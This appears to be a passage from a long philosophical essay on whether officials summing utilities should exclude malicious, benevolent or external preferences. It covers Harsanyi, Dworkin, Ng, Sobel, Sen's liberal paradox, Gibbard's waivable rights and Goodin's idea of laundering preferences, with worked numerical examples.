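Suppose 62 people live in a village. Two of them, A and B, care only about their own lives. The other sixty each like A and dislike B. Each of the sixty adds 0.02 of A's welfare to his own utility and subtracts 0.02 of B's, where welfare means how well a person's own life is going. Writing *w* for welfare and *u* for utility, each of them has

*uᵢ* = *wᵢ* + 0.02*w*ₐ − 0.02*w*ᵦ.

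If an official adds up all 62 utilities, A's welfare gets a weight of 1 from A's own utility and 0.02 from the affection of each of sixty other people, for a total of 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Hostility toward B reduces the weight on B's welfare to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The official can leave out only the hostility, or both the hostility and the affection.

| What the official counts | Weight of A's welfare | Weight of B's welfare |
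|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything except malice | 2.2 | 1 |
| Neither malice nor affection | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose the village doctor has one course of a medicine that would raise A's welfare by 10 units or B's by 20. If all preferences count, treating A adds 22 to the total and treating B subtracts 4, so throwing the medicine away would be better than giving it to B. If the official leaves out the malice toward B, the figures are 22 for A and 20 for B, and A still gets the medicine. B gets it only if the official also leaves out the affection for A, which makes the figures 10 and 20.

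Removing only malice therefore gives B some protection, because his welfare regains its full weight and his suffering no longer counts as a benefit to anybody. Benevolence by itself can never reduce the weight of a person's welfare or make his suffering count as a benefit, since it only adds positive weight. Someone who objects to malice because it turns a person's pain into a public gain can consistently exclude it and keep benevolence.

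But B still loses a medicine that would do him twice as much good, because people like someone else. Affection for everyone except B would put him in much the same position. If the sixty gave the same 0.02 to everybody but him, each other villager's welfare would have a weight of about 2.2, and B's would have less than half of that. If their affection were 0.2, the others' weight would be about 13. In a large and affectionate society, an official who excluded only malice would rarely have a reason to hurt B for its own sake, but would hardly ever have a reason to help him if that made anyone else worse off.

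Whether benevolent preferences should be excluded therefore depends on the reason for excluding malicious ones. Harsanyi's original argument gives no reason to exclude benevolence, while Dworkin's concern for equality gives the same reason to exclude both. But equality is a strong objection only to selective benevolence, not to caring about everyone equally. If the sixty each added 0.02 of every other villager's welfare, A and B would have a weight of 2.2 and each of the sixty a weight of 2.18, so the official would make almost the same decisions as if she had ignored their benevolence. Chang directs his own argument against altruistic preferences that discriminate between people.

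One compromise would be to count malice at a discount. Sen needed only this much to reject welfarism, but a fixed discount, like weaker hatred in the persecution example, only raises the number of haters needed to reduce the weight of B's welfare to zero. That number is 50 if their hostility counts fully and 500 if it counts for a tenth, and any more haters make the weight negative. Chang concludes that malice has to be excluded completely. An official could also limit the total effect of hostility, so that it could reduce the weight of B's welfare to a half but no further. But once the haters reached that limit, she would be ignoring every additional hater, so she would still need a reason for excluding some people's malice.

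### Concern that people feel and concern that they do not

The sixty villagers might care about A in different ways. Ng distinguishes "minding", in which another person's welfare affects someone's own happiness, from "concerning", in which she gives that welfare weight in her choices beyond any effect on her happiness. A woman who is miserable about a famine minds it. If she gives away so much money that the pleasure of helping does not make up for the loss, she also shows concern. Ng would count her misery and her pleasure but not her concern.

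Economists have told Ng that pure concern is impossible, because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for doing so. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil forces a person to press one of two buttons within two seconds. One button gives her 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everybody else to hell. The other gives her 999 trillion units and gives everybody else a very good life. She will forget this world as soon as she presses a button, so she can't feel guilty afterwards. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, even though the first would make them happier.

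He then shows the effect of including such concern in a sum of utilities. Person 1 cares only about himself. Person 2's utility is her own welfare plus half of person 1's.

| State | Welfare of 1 | Welfare of 2 | Utility of 2 | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| *y* | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| *z* | 8 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

Suppose only *x* and *y* are possible. The sum of utilities favours *y*, because it counts person 1's welfare one and a half times and person 2's only once. Person 2 is generous enough to accept *z* in place of *x*, but she prefers *x* to *y*. An official who follows the sum of utilities therefore uses her generosity to impose a sacrifice that she would not choose. Ng concludes that an official should add up welfare instead, since that sum already counts person 1's welfare in full.

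Ng disagrees with Dworkin and the later Harsanyi about feelings that concern other people. In one of his examples, either S or M will die, and the choice is made by lot. S is single and has no close friends, while M has many relatives who love her and would suffer badly. Most people would hope that M survives, and Ng sees no double counting in this, because the relatives' suffering is additional to M's death. He also asks how anyone could disregard a mother's sorrow at her child's death merely because it concerns someone else, when that grief might be worse for her than starvation.

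Ng writes mainly about altruism, but he treats malice the same way, so his rule is a poor defence against it. The weights are still 2.2 and −0.2 if the villagers' affection and hostility consist entirely of feelings, and they are 1.6 and 0.4 if half consists of feelings. The torturer in Sen's example enjoys what he does, so his pleasure counts in full. Ng's rule excludes only cold malice, as when a man would pay to have a rival ruined but would get no happiness from it. Ng allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may force officials to disregard many felt preferences about others, but that argument is separate from the one about double counting.

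His rule also requires officials to accept that happiness is what ultimately matters, which Harsanyi denied. Harsanyi wrote that parents who make sacrifices for their children aim mainly at the children's happiness, and that any happiness of their own is secondary. He used such cases to show that people want more than pleasant experiences, but he still left altruism out of social utility. Ng argues that the logic of Harsanyi's position leads to counting only happiness. That doesn't fully follow, because someone who excludes every preference about other people can still count a scholar's wish to solve a problem, even if solving it makes her no happier.

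### How counting everything can penalise altruists

David Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, reaches a similar result without relying on happiness. He uses an example from Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago must divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if Iago's share would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks an even split is fair. If an official treats both wishes as ordinary preferences and splits the difference, Desdemona's fairness leaves her with one quarter of the cake and Iago with three quarters.

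Sobel adds that Desdemona does even worse if she accepts the official's method as her idea of morality. She now thinks Iago ought to have three quarters, so she prefers that, and the method splits the difference again. Her share falls to an eighth, then to a sixteenth, and the process ends only when she wants Iago to have the whole cake. Arrow, replying to Gibbard, wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable" but that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

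Leaving out Desdemona's sense of fairness solves this problem and lets the official divide the cake evenly between two people who each want it. But Sobel does not think officials should count only well-being. Someone may care more about saving 10,000 acres of rain forest than about a boost to her own career, without believing that saving the forest would make her life go better. An official who counts only her well-being ignores what matters most to her. Sobel compares this official to a waiter who asks a customer what she would want if health did not matter, and then brings her ice cream even though she ordered a salad.

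His alternative, which he calls the autonomy principle, is to let people choose which of their concerns should have weight, provided they understand how the official will combine them with everyone else's. They would not control how much weight they had overall. Desdemona would ask for cake, because she would know that the method of division already accounts for fairness. An environmentalist could give her weight to the forest.

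This solution works well for altruists but offers little protection against malice. A man who fully understood the method could still use his weight to try to ruin his neighbour. Sobel wants to stop people from strategically misstating their preferences, but the hater may be sincere. At most, the principle leaves him less weight to use for his own needs.

### Children, strangers and the dead

How much we lose by ignoring people's concern for others depends on whether those others are already in the sum. A child in the village is already included, so if the official ignores the parents' wish that their child recover from an illness, the official still counts the child's recovery in full. On Ng's rule, the official also counts the parents' relief. The official leaves out only the further weight the parents would give to the child at the expense of their own happiness, and it is hard to see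 who suffers from this omission. The parents would suffer from a filter that also left out their grief, because their pain would count for nothing.

Strangers may fare worse. Suppose the official adds up only the villagers' welfare, and each of the sixty villagers gives a weight of 0.02 to the welfare of a refugee across the border. The refugee's welfare then has a total weight of 1.2 if she counts their concern and zero if she ignores it. Counting their concern isn't double counting, because the refugee's welfare isn't otherwise counted. Ng himself states the condition that the social sum must already take full account of the other person's welfare. An official who excludes benevolence should therefore count the welfare of everyone her decision affects. If she can't, excluding only malice is better for outsiders, because it counts other people's kindness toward them but not other people's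 hostility.

The preferences of the dead are harder to include. A widow living abroad may want the town to leave her husband's grave undisturbed, even though she would never know if it were moved. Neither of them would feel anything, so Ng's view would give the move no weight. On a view that counts preferences, a filter like Dworkin's would remove her wish because it is external. The husband may also have expressed a wish about his grave while alive. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed that a desire bears on a person's well-being only if what he desires logically requires him to exist at the time, which would exclude the husband's wish. Sobel doubts that this test is right, because someone's wish that his estate be well managed after his death may be connected with how well his life went.

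Dworkin's filter also excludes some preferences about people's own lives. He argued that if someone wants less of a good so that others can have more, her preference is "parasitic" on an external one and should not count. Chang points out that this can have strange results. If an environmentalist gets satisfaction from sorting her rubbish because she believes it helps others, an official who ignores this satisfaction counts only the time and effort, and so has a reason to make her recycle less, even by force if enforcement is cheap enough. Kaplow and Shavell similarly object that an opera singer who performs mainly for the pleasure of pleasing an audience would have to stop. Chang revises the filter to count preferences about how to live one's own life, whatever moral belief lies behind them, and to exclude preferences about how others should live. The revision lets the environmentalist's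 satisfaction count but does not help in the cases of the refugee and the widow.

### Envy and a sense of injustice

Harsanyi put envy and resentment on the same list as sadism, but people who object to an injustice often feel resentment too. Suppose two tenants want their town to end a local landlord's tax exemption, though neither would save any money from the change. One cannot bear to see the landlord's new car, and the other believes the landlord bribed an official to get the exemption.

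As with the colleagues who opposed Ruth's promotion, correcting a false belief about the bribe would remove one tenant's preference and leave the other's, but both preferences would remain if there really was a bribe. Chang notes that Harsanyi based social utility only on people's personal preferences, not their moral ones. Harsanyi could therefore leave out the second tenant's wish as moral and the first tenant's as envious, and Dworkin would leave out both as external. Since both wishes are left out, neither theorist has to determine which tenant has which motive to calculate the total.

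Officials should still investigate the second tenant's claim about the bribe, instead of weighing her annoyance. If she is right, that is a reason to end the exemption, however many tenants resent it. The boundary matters much more to someone who wants to exclude malice but count people's wishes for a fair society, as Manski's broader view of welfare would allow. That person needs to know whether the tenant who talks about fairness cares about it or merely hates the landlord.

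Some writers have looked for a narrower filter to make this easier. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. This would keep the second tenant's preference and exclude the Nazi's. But it would also keep the first tenant's and a sadist's, since a person can envy someone, or enjoy their suffering, while considering them an equal. The legal scholar Larry Alexander notes that people may think it immoral for women to perform certain roles without believing that women are worth less than men. A filter that excludes only contempt would keep that preference, even though the preference could close a profession to women as effectively as contempt would.

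Envy is also hard to separate from self-interest. The landlord may use the money he saves to outbid the first tenant for a house. The tenant then has a personal reason to oppose the exemption, and both Harsanyi and Dworkin would count that reason. They would have to work out how much of his opposition would remain if he already had a house, and leave out only that part. Dworkin turned to rights because he did not think a democracy could do this, since a vote does not show which part of a preference is personal and which is external.

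## The view that rights should protect people from hostile preferences

Many constitutions forbid a town from banning a religious sect's services, even if the town's residents despise the sect. Officials can then count residents' preferences without screening out hostile ones, because limits on what officials may decide protect the sect. Goodin calls such a limit an output filter.

### Whose walls they are

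Sen's torture example was about where a person's utility comes from, but he also objected that welfarism ignores people's rights. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from the common objection that majority rule is illiberal. If you want the walls of your own home to be pink, you should be able to have them that way, even if most of the community would rather see them white.

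Suppose that painting your walls white would lower your utility by 5 units and raise that of each of ten neighbours by one unit, and that moving a bus stop would have the same effects on everyone's utility. A welfarist has to treat the two proposals alike, because welfarists judge proposals only by the utilities that result. Someone who would move the bus stop but leave your walls alone is also taking into account that the walls are yours.

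Sen argued that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a very small amount of personal liberty, although it seems to leave room for such rights because it applies only when everyone agrees. Chang reports that Sen regarded the principle as a weak form of welfarism, since it makes all other facts irrelevant whenever everybody ranks two outcomes the same way.

### The prude and the lewd man

Sen's example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Either the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

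| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man wants to read it, but would enjoy having the prude read it even more.

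Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude". The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody". Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the weak Pareto principle "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

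Sen proved that this problem is general. No rule can handle every possible preference profile, respect the weak Pareto principle and give each of two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. His proof requires only that some outcome be best, not that the ranking be transitive. It also doesn't use Arrow's condition that the ranking of a pair depend only on people's views of that pair.

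The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted the proof but denied that Sen's condition captured liberalism. Sen wrote in his 1971 response, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, that he had been afraid of disputes over definitions. He later called the condition "libertarianism", but the dispute continued because most proposed solutions change either what a right is or what counts as agreement.

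### Caring more about the other man's reading

The contradiction arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Suppose the prude would lose 2 units of utility by reading the book and 3 if the lewd man read it. The lewd man would gain 2 by reading it and 3 if the prude did.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd man | Sum | Sum without wishes about the other man |
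|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | −2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| The lewd man reads it | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

A utilitarian who counts every preference gives the book to the prude. An official who leaves out external preferences, as Dworkin proposed, gives it to the lewd man, although both men would prefer the prude to have it. Filtering preferences can therefore conflict with the Pareto principle in the same way that a right can.

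If the prude lost only 1 unit from the lewd man's reading, he would rather the lewd man read the book than read it himself. The two men would then disagree about who should read it, and the ranking would be consistent, with the lewd man reading it ranked first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last. The contradiction therefore disappears if just one of the men cares more about his own reading than about the other's.

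In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau stated this condition using rankings alone. Suppose one person has the final say between *a* and *b* and prefers *a*, while another has the final say between *c* and *d* and prefers *c*. A circle forms only if both of them prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*. The first person must then rank them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second must rank them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Each ranks the other person's two outcomes first and last, reversing that person's order, with his own two in between. Blau called such preferences meddlesome, and in a society of two the conflict occurs only if both people have them.

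One response is to assume that such preferences do not occur. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* calls this kind of restriction a standard escape from the paradox. It also argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom leads to a similar contradiction, so adopting a different theory of freedom may not help. But a right that works only when nobody meddles is a poor defence against hostile people, and suspending rights whenever everybody meddles has the same weakness.

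Meddling need not be malicious, and the example does not depend on why the two men meddle. In Chang's version, the thought of the lewd man's enjoyment distresses the prude, and the lewd man looks forward to the prude's shock. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version by the philosopher G. A. Cohen where the lewd man wants to corrupt the prude and the prude thinks it less dangerous to read the book himself. In a third version, the lewd man might believe that the novel would free the prude from years of shame. The rankings are the same in all three, but the lewd man wants the prude to suffer only in Chang's version.

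### Preferences that people do not want counted

Sen's own solution, in 1976, was to limit the Pareto principle. He conceded the central importance of the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members want. But he pointed out that a person can have a preference without wanting it to affect a public decision. The lewd man, for example, may say that he would love the prude to read the book but that whether the prude reads it is none of his business.

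If the lewd man withholds this preference, the two men no longer count as unanimous. Their protected choices then settle the ranking, and the lewd man reads the book. Sen showed more generally that rights are compatible with this conditional Pareto principle if at least one person respects other people's rights in this way.

A preference profile does not include the information needed to apply this rule. The lewd man's ranking is the same whether or not he wants it counted, so society also has to know his second-order preference. If both men want all their preferences counted, the contradiction returns. Sen thought society should still sometimes reject a unanimous preference if it was illiberal, which requires someone to judge the reasons behind it.

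Suppose a father and his adult son share a house with a leaking roof. The father would prefer that nobody climb up, but he would rather go himself than send his son, who gets dizzy. The son wants the roof mended, preferably by his father, a retired roofer, but otherwise by himself. Each has a right to decide whether he climbs. Their rankings match those of the prude and the lewd man, with climbing in place of reading, and produce the same circle. Yet few people would object if the two followed their shared preference and the father went up. Anyone who accepts this agreement but rejects the one about the book because of the reasons behind it is letting people's reasons count.

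### Rights that people can give up

Allan Gibbard's 1974 solution keeps the Pareto principle but lets people waive their rights. The prude has the right to refuse to read the book. But if he refuses, the lewd man will use his own right to read it, which the prude would like even less than reading it himself. The prude therefore has a reason to waive his right, and the resulting ranking puts the prude reading the book first, the lewd man reading it second, and nobody reading it last. The two men could also sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to.

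Gibbard thought it might be too paternalistic to stop them. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whom Chang quotes, called Sen "transparently wrong" to consider the result illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights. Chang agrees. His own procedure puts the Pareto principle above fairness, which extends Gibbard's idea from rights to fairness in general.

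One of Sen's objections to Gibbard's system was that the Pareto principle always overrides personal rights, so people's wishes about each other take priority over their wishes about their own lives. Chang answers that this happens only when each person ranks his own wishes in that order. A stranger's hostility cannot override the prude's right unless the prude agrees. This is an important safeguard against malice, and it makes Gibbard's result less alarming than Sen suggested.

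Sen also doubted that the contract would work, because the lewd man could not be sure that the prude was reading the book. Chang considers this a practical problem that does not affect whether the exchange would be good if it happened. But to enforce the contract, someone would have to monitor what a man reads in private, and a liberal may object to that more than to either man's choice of book.

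Sen's third reply was that two people who believe in minding their own business might refuse to sign. Chang argued that in that case they don't prefer the exchange, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. Sen answered that both might still be happier with it, because he defined utility as happiness or a person's own conception of his well-being, not as whatever he chooses. The economist Dennis Mueller concluded that the answer depends on whether a person's liberal values are part of his preferences or a constraint on them. Chang has the better argument about what society should do. It would be odd to try to make two people happier by forcing on them an exchange they both reject.

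The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people first settle certain features of the world by exercising their rights, and that society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. The lewd man decides to read the book, the prude decides not to, and nothing is left for society to choose. Both would have preferred that the prude read it instead, but on Nozick's view this does not entitle anyone to overrule their decisions.

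Brian Barry also thought that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. In his 1986 essay on objectionable preferences, Barry wrote that Sen's version was "antithetical" to a liberalism that values people's freedom to make their own choices. A liberal of Barry's kind can defend two people's power to make a bargain and still think the bargain is bad.

The title of Barry's essay refers to Graham Greene's novel *Doctor Fischer of Geneva or The Bomb Party*, which presents a harder case than Sen's. Fischer, a millionaire who enjoys degrading people, gives his dinner guests expensive presents if they let him humiliate them. Everyone at the table prefers the party to an evening at home, so on Gibbard's view the guests may waive their right to decent treatment. They are already rich and could stay at home, so it is hard to object that they are not free to refuse. Rights that people can waive do not answer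 the objection that Fischer is cruel.

Such agreements also need the consent of everyone they affect. White homeowners in some American cities signed covenants promising not to sell to black buyers. Those who signed may all have been satisfied, but the families they shut out had not consented. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the United States Supreme Court held that states could not enforce these covenants.

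### Rights against decisions that hatred would produce

Dworkin defended rights for a different reason, because elections mix personal preferences with the external ones he wanted to exclude. Suppose 100 voters decide whether to ban a sect's meeting hall. Thirty want the ban because of the traffic, 25 because they despise the sect, and 45 oppose it. The ban passes by 55 to 45. Without the 25 hostile votes it would fail by 45 to 30, but the ballots look the same whatever the voters' reasons.

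Since a democracy cannot correct each vote, Dworkin proposed to identify in advance the kinds of decision that external preferences would probably determine. His examples are limits on free expression and on people's personal and sexual relations. Individuals get rights that override the majority's wishes on these matters, and the majority decides the rest. A right to worship would block the ban even in a town where all 55 supporters cared only about traffic. This method would allow some such mistakes in return for reliable protection elsewhere.

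Kaplow and Shavell also see rights as a way to restrain officials who might fail to maximise welfare, but they count the satisfaction of hostile preferences as part of welfare. Chang points out that their rights therefore protect people only against officials who fail to maximise welfare. On his view, people also need protection from an official who measures everyone's satisfaction accurately and finds that persecution would increase it.

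A right of this kind holds regardless of the size of the majority. A right against persecution would protect people as firmly if 50 million others supported persecuting them as if 50 did.

Officials also need to know much less to enforce rights than to judge people's motives. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution prohibits laws forbidding black people to live in white neighbourhoods (*Buchanan v. Warley*, 1917) and laws against interracial marriage (*Loving v. Virginia*, 1967). After these rulings, a judge could see from the text of such a law that it was invalid without asking why anyone had voted for it, so voters could not save the law by hiding their motives. Interracial couples could know before marrying that the state would have to recognise their marriage, and legislators could know which laws would fail.

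But somebody has to judge motives when the rights are first chosen. Dworkin's method requires predicting which decisions would come from hostility. This is easier than examining each voter, because it concerns general tendencies and can draw on a country's history, but it will still miss new targets of hatred. If the majority chooses the rights, it may also want to leave out the group that most needs protection.

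### Where the protection stops

A right also needs exact limits. Dworkin would let people read pornography in private but would allow restrictions on displaying it in public. He thought it impossible in practice to separate passers-by who condemn the display on moral grounds from those who simply don't want to see it. Under Chang's revised filter, even a moral objection to public display can count if it concerns the sexual experience people want for themselves. So the protection depends on whether the right covers reading, buying or displaying the book, and the idea of a private sphere doesn't specify which of these it covers.

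Badly specified rights can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. In an example of Gibbard's, two people each have the right to choose the colour of their own walls. One wants his walls to match the other's, and the other wants hers to be different. If both start with white, she changes to yellow. He then changes to yellow, she goes back to white, and he follows her. At each step somebody exercises a right, so every combination of colours ranks below another. The conflict would disappear if each person's right covered only the act of painting, and not how the result compares with the neighbour's walls.

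Malice can also influence choices that no right forbids. Suppose a city needs a waste depot and may legally build it in the east or the west. Eastern residents would lose 140 units of utility if it were built near them, and western residents would lose 100, so it should go in the west. But 60 people elsewhere dislike the easterners and would each gain one unit from their annoyance. This reduces the net loss from the eastern site to 80, so the depot goes there. Nobody has a right to live in a city without waste depots, and a right that barred both sites would leave the city with nowhere to put its waste.

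The city could give people a right against decisions made out of hostility. But the eastern site is lawful if officials choose it for good reasons, so a court would have to find out why they chose it. The Supreme Court could enforce such a right in *Palmore v. Sidoti*, the custody case, because the Florida judge had stated his reason openly. If he had written only that the father offered a more stable home, it would have been much harder for the mother to show that the decision was based on prejudice.

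Private people can use their permitted choices in the same way. Suppose Carl may build a three-metre fence on his own land, and he offers not to block Dora's sunlight if she cuts down the tree her late husband planted. Each has a right to decide about their own property. Dora would rather lose the tree than the light, so she accepts, and Carl, who has no use for a fence, gets what he wanted. If rights are alienable, nobody has violated hers. To forbid the bargain, a law could limit the height of all fences, including useful ones, or forbid only those built out of spite. The second law would require a court to find out why Carl wanted the fence.

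Rights thus protect people best when lawmakers can describe the harmful decision without mentioning anyone's motive, and less well when people act on hostility through ordinary choices about sites, budgets and fences. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, objects more fundamentally that a system of rights still counts degrading preferences, even when it stops them from deciding the outcome.

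## Goodin's proposal: include people's reasons in utility information

Goodin wants officials to stop counting degrading preferences, but he also wants public decisions to depend on what people want. Philosophers call a principle want-regarding if it judges outcomes by how far people get what they want, and utilitarianism is the best-known example. Critics ask how anyone could respect a principle that requires officials to satisfy vicious preferences. Goodin replied in *Laundering preferences* (1986), which he included in his 1995 book. Laundering preferences means correcting some or setting them aside before counting the rest. He argued that the same person's other preferences often give officials a reason to do this.

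Suppose Owen asks the council to close a hostel because he hates the people who live there. A social choice theorist records only that he ranks closing it above leaving it open. Goodin proposes that officials also consider why Owen wants this, what else he wants and how his desires are connected. They might learn that he is ashamed of his hatred and hopes his children won't pick it up. An official who then ignores the hatred is siding with one of Owen's wishes against another. If she ignored it because the residents have rights, her reason would not depend on what Owen wants.

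### Whether reasons are utility information

Sen used the term "non-utility information" for every fact about an outcome apart from people's utilities, including the motives behind those utilities. Goodin thinks this excludes too much from utility information. The facts about Owen's shame and his hopes for his children are facts about what Owen wants, but because economists usually reduce a person's preferences to a ranking, they treat everything behind the ranking as a separate subject. Chang agrees that Sen's term may be misleading but keeps using it.

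Despite their different terms, both sides would let officials distinguish redistribution from torture in Sen's example, where person 1 has 7 units of utility either way. If person 1 is ashamed of his sadism and wants nobody to act on it, an official can subtract the 3 units that person 1 gains from the torture.

| State | Person 1, raw | Person 1, laundered | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: nothing | 4 | 4 | 10 |
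| *y*: redistribution | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| *z*: torture | 7 | 4 | 8 |

After the subtraction, nobody is better off in *z* than in *x*, and person 2 is worse off. An official who ranks outcomes by these laundered numbers alone is a welfarist with respect to them. But her ranking violates Pareto indifference on the raw numbers, and Blackorby and colleagues used that condition to derive welfarism. So she has to explain why the laundered numbers are the right ones.

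The official's explanation depends on where her reason for the subtraction came from. Sen called a morality "utility-supported" if it uses people's utilities but takes the weights for different kinds of utility from somewhere else. Goodin distinguishes his proposal from these moralities because he wants the grounds for discounting a preference to come from the person's utilities too. If person 1 is ashamed of his sadism, the official can say that she is following his own wishes. But if he isn't, and she subtracts the 3 units because she finds sadism vile, she is using the information about his motive only to decide where to apply her own standard, and Sen's term would be the right description.

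The source of the reason also affects how damaging Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is. In the earlier example, Carl and Dora both preferred digging up her roses, with compensation and vouchers, to a new bench. Carl's 10.5 units from the digging included 5 from spite. If he wishes he were rid of the spite and wants the council to ignore it, the digging is worth only 5.5 to him, against 10 for the bench, and he and Dora no longer agree. If he stands by his spite, they do agree, and a council that ignores it overrules them both. Goodin can therefore avoid the theorem's objection only when Carl himself accepts the ground for laundering his preferences.

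Goodin admits that social choice theorists do not usually ask for people's reasons and that their models could not process them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things the theory combines. Goodin would add the reasons behind preferences. In his view, theorists reduced utility to a single ranking to make their subject mathematically tractable, and lost a good deal by doing so.

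### Filtering before the count or after it

Goodin points out that applying an output filter earlier can't replace an input filter, which keeps some preferences from being counted. Suppose a legislature strikes every persecuting measure off the agenda before anyone votes. Hostile people can still vote out of hatred on the measures that remain. If the legislature also strikes every measure that might attract hateful votes, it stops people from supporting those measures for decent reasons.

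In the waste depot example, 60 people's dislike of the easterners tipped the city's decision towards the eastern site. An output filter would have to rule out that site even in a year when it was the better one. An input filter would remove only the spite, so the depot would go in the west.

Goodin also complains that defenders of rights struggle to say where the protected area ends. A common answer is that the state should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that every action affects somebody else. Mill, however, meant actions that do not damage those interests of others that ought to count as rights. But nobody can use that definition to explain which rights people should have, since applying it requires already knowing them.

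Goodin finds a better basis for rights in the philosopher Stanley Benn's idea of respect for persons. Benn defines a person as someone who is aware of himself as an agent, can have projects, and can judge how well they are going. Respecting a person requires leaving him reasonably free to form and pursue projects. Goodin accepts this but argues that respect for persons supports input filters even more strongly than it supports rights.

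### What it means to count a degrading wish

People show respect or disrespect through their attitudes and motives as well as their actions. A government that counts a wish to humiliate a minority treats that wish as a reason for acting. Goodin argues that the government thereby disrespects the minority, even if a constitutional right then stops the policy.

Suppose a town's officials consider forcing members of a sect to wear badges. In their report, they count the pleasure that 600 residents would take in the sect's humiliation as a benefit of 600 units, but they recommend against the badges because the constitution forbids them. A member of the sect who reads the report won't have to wear a badge, but she learns that the officials regard her humiliation as a benefit that the town is not allowed to have. They could have spared her that by leaving out the 600 units.

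A utilitarian might reply that counting a pleasure is not approving of it. She may think a popular song is dreadful and still count the pleasure people take in it. This fairly describes the utilitarian's own attitude, but it may not help the woman reading the report, who has lost something whatever the official had in mind. Goodin's argument is weaker when nobody will ever see the calculation, because he is chiefly concerned with official approval of mean motives, and it is harder to say how an official gives that approval by entering a figure in a hidden spreadsheet.

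A larger difficulty is that the argument starts from the victims' self-respect, not from anything the haters want. Officials could count the insult as a loss, but enough hostile residents would outweigh it. To exclude hatred whatever the numbers, Goodin has to make respect a condition for counting a preference. That would be an ideal-regarding principle, which judges outcomes by some standard other than what people want. The argument from self-respect is therefore a good reason to prefer input filters, but it doesn't by itself show that a want-regarding theorist can justify such a filter.

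He offers five grounds for that, each meant to come from people's preferences themselves or from the practice of adding them up. A hard case for all five is an imaginary man, Victor, who wants his neighbour Paul to suffer. Victor knows all the facts, has thought about them calmly, and is glad to be someone who enjoys Paul's pain. He needs no favours from anyone, and he would enjoy the pain just as much if Paul had no more legal standing than a cow.

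### Choices that misreport preferences

The easiest preferences to launder are those that people do not really have. Goodin notes that people choose without the relevant information, without foreseeing what they will want later, or without a vivid sense of the alternatives. They also respond to how a question is framed, and sometimes they choose whatever lets them avoid responsibility. A resident might tick a box marked "protect the neighbourhood" but refuse to tick one marked "close the hostel", although both refer to the same plan. An official who wants to satisfy the resident's preferences has to look at the reasons behind those answers.

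Goodin does not think this gives officials a general licence to correct people. He grants that there may be something wrong with forcing people into a bargain because it would suit them better, and that people are entitled to get some choices wrong. But a choice that feeds into a collective decision affects everyone. He thinks it would be worse to base such a decision on a report that officials know is misleading when they can get a truer one by asking people directly or inferring it from other evidence.

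Harsanyi corrected preferences in much the same way before he excluded the hostile ones. The correction removes any hatred that depends on a false rumour or a moment of anger, which may include much actual hatred. It doesn't remove Victor's hatred, because he has made no mistake. It also treats malice and benevolence alike, since an official could set aside a donor's wish to support a charity that turned out to be a fraud.

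### Forbearance in return for forbearance

People often agree to give up chances to gain at each other's expense, because each would lose more from what others do than he would gain from what he does himself. Goodin extends this reasoning to preferences. People may agree to withdraw their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. An official who ignores those wishes is then carrying out the agreement.

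Suppose a town has two equal factions, each with its own festival. Each faction would gain 2 units from seeing the other's festival banned and lose 5 if its own were banned. If the town bans both, each faction ends up 3 units worse off. Both therefore do better if they agree that the council should ignore what they want done to each other. Goodin mentions that people may also make such a pact because they see that a struggle for status is self-defeating, or that racial hatred reinforces itself and is easier to stop early.

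If one faction has 95 per cent of the voters, however, nobody can ban its festival, so it would gain nothing from forbearance and would give up the 2 units it could get by banning the small faction's festival. Goodin concedes that there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority can be sure it will never need. If the majority tolerates rules that protect them, he writes, it must be because people have taken moral principles to heart. This ground therefore does not cover the groups that most need protection, including the small minority in Williams's example.

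It fails with Victor for the same reason. Goodin allows the agreement to be hypothetical, so he might say that Victor would have agreed if he had not known how secure his position was. But Victor does know, and he wants to use his advantage. An official who asks what Victor would have accepted without that advantage is applying a standard of fairness that Victor does not hold.

### What people want to want

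Some philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, think that second-order preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, distinguish persons from other animals. Goodin counts moral principles, personal ideals, ideals for society and the responsibilities of a role as second-order preferences. When someone acts on a desire he wishes he did not have, such as the hatred Owen is ashamed of, officials can ignore that desire out of respect for his own view of it.

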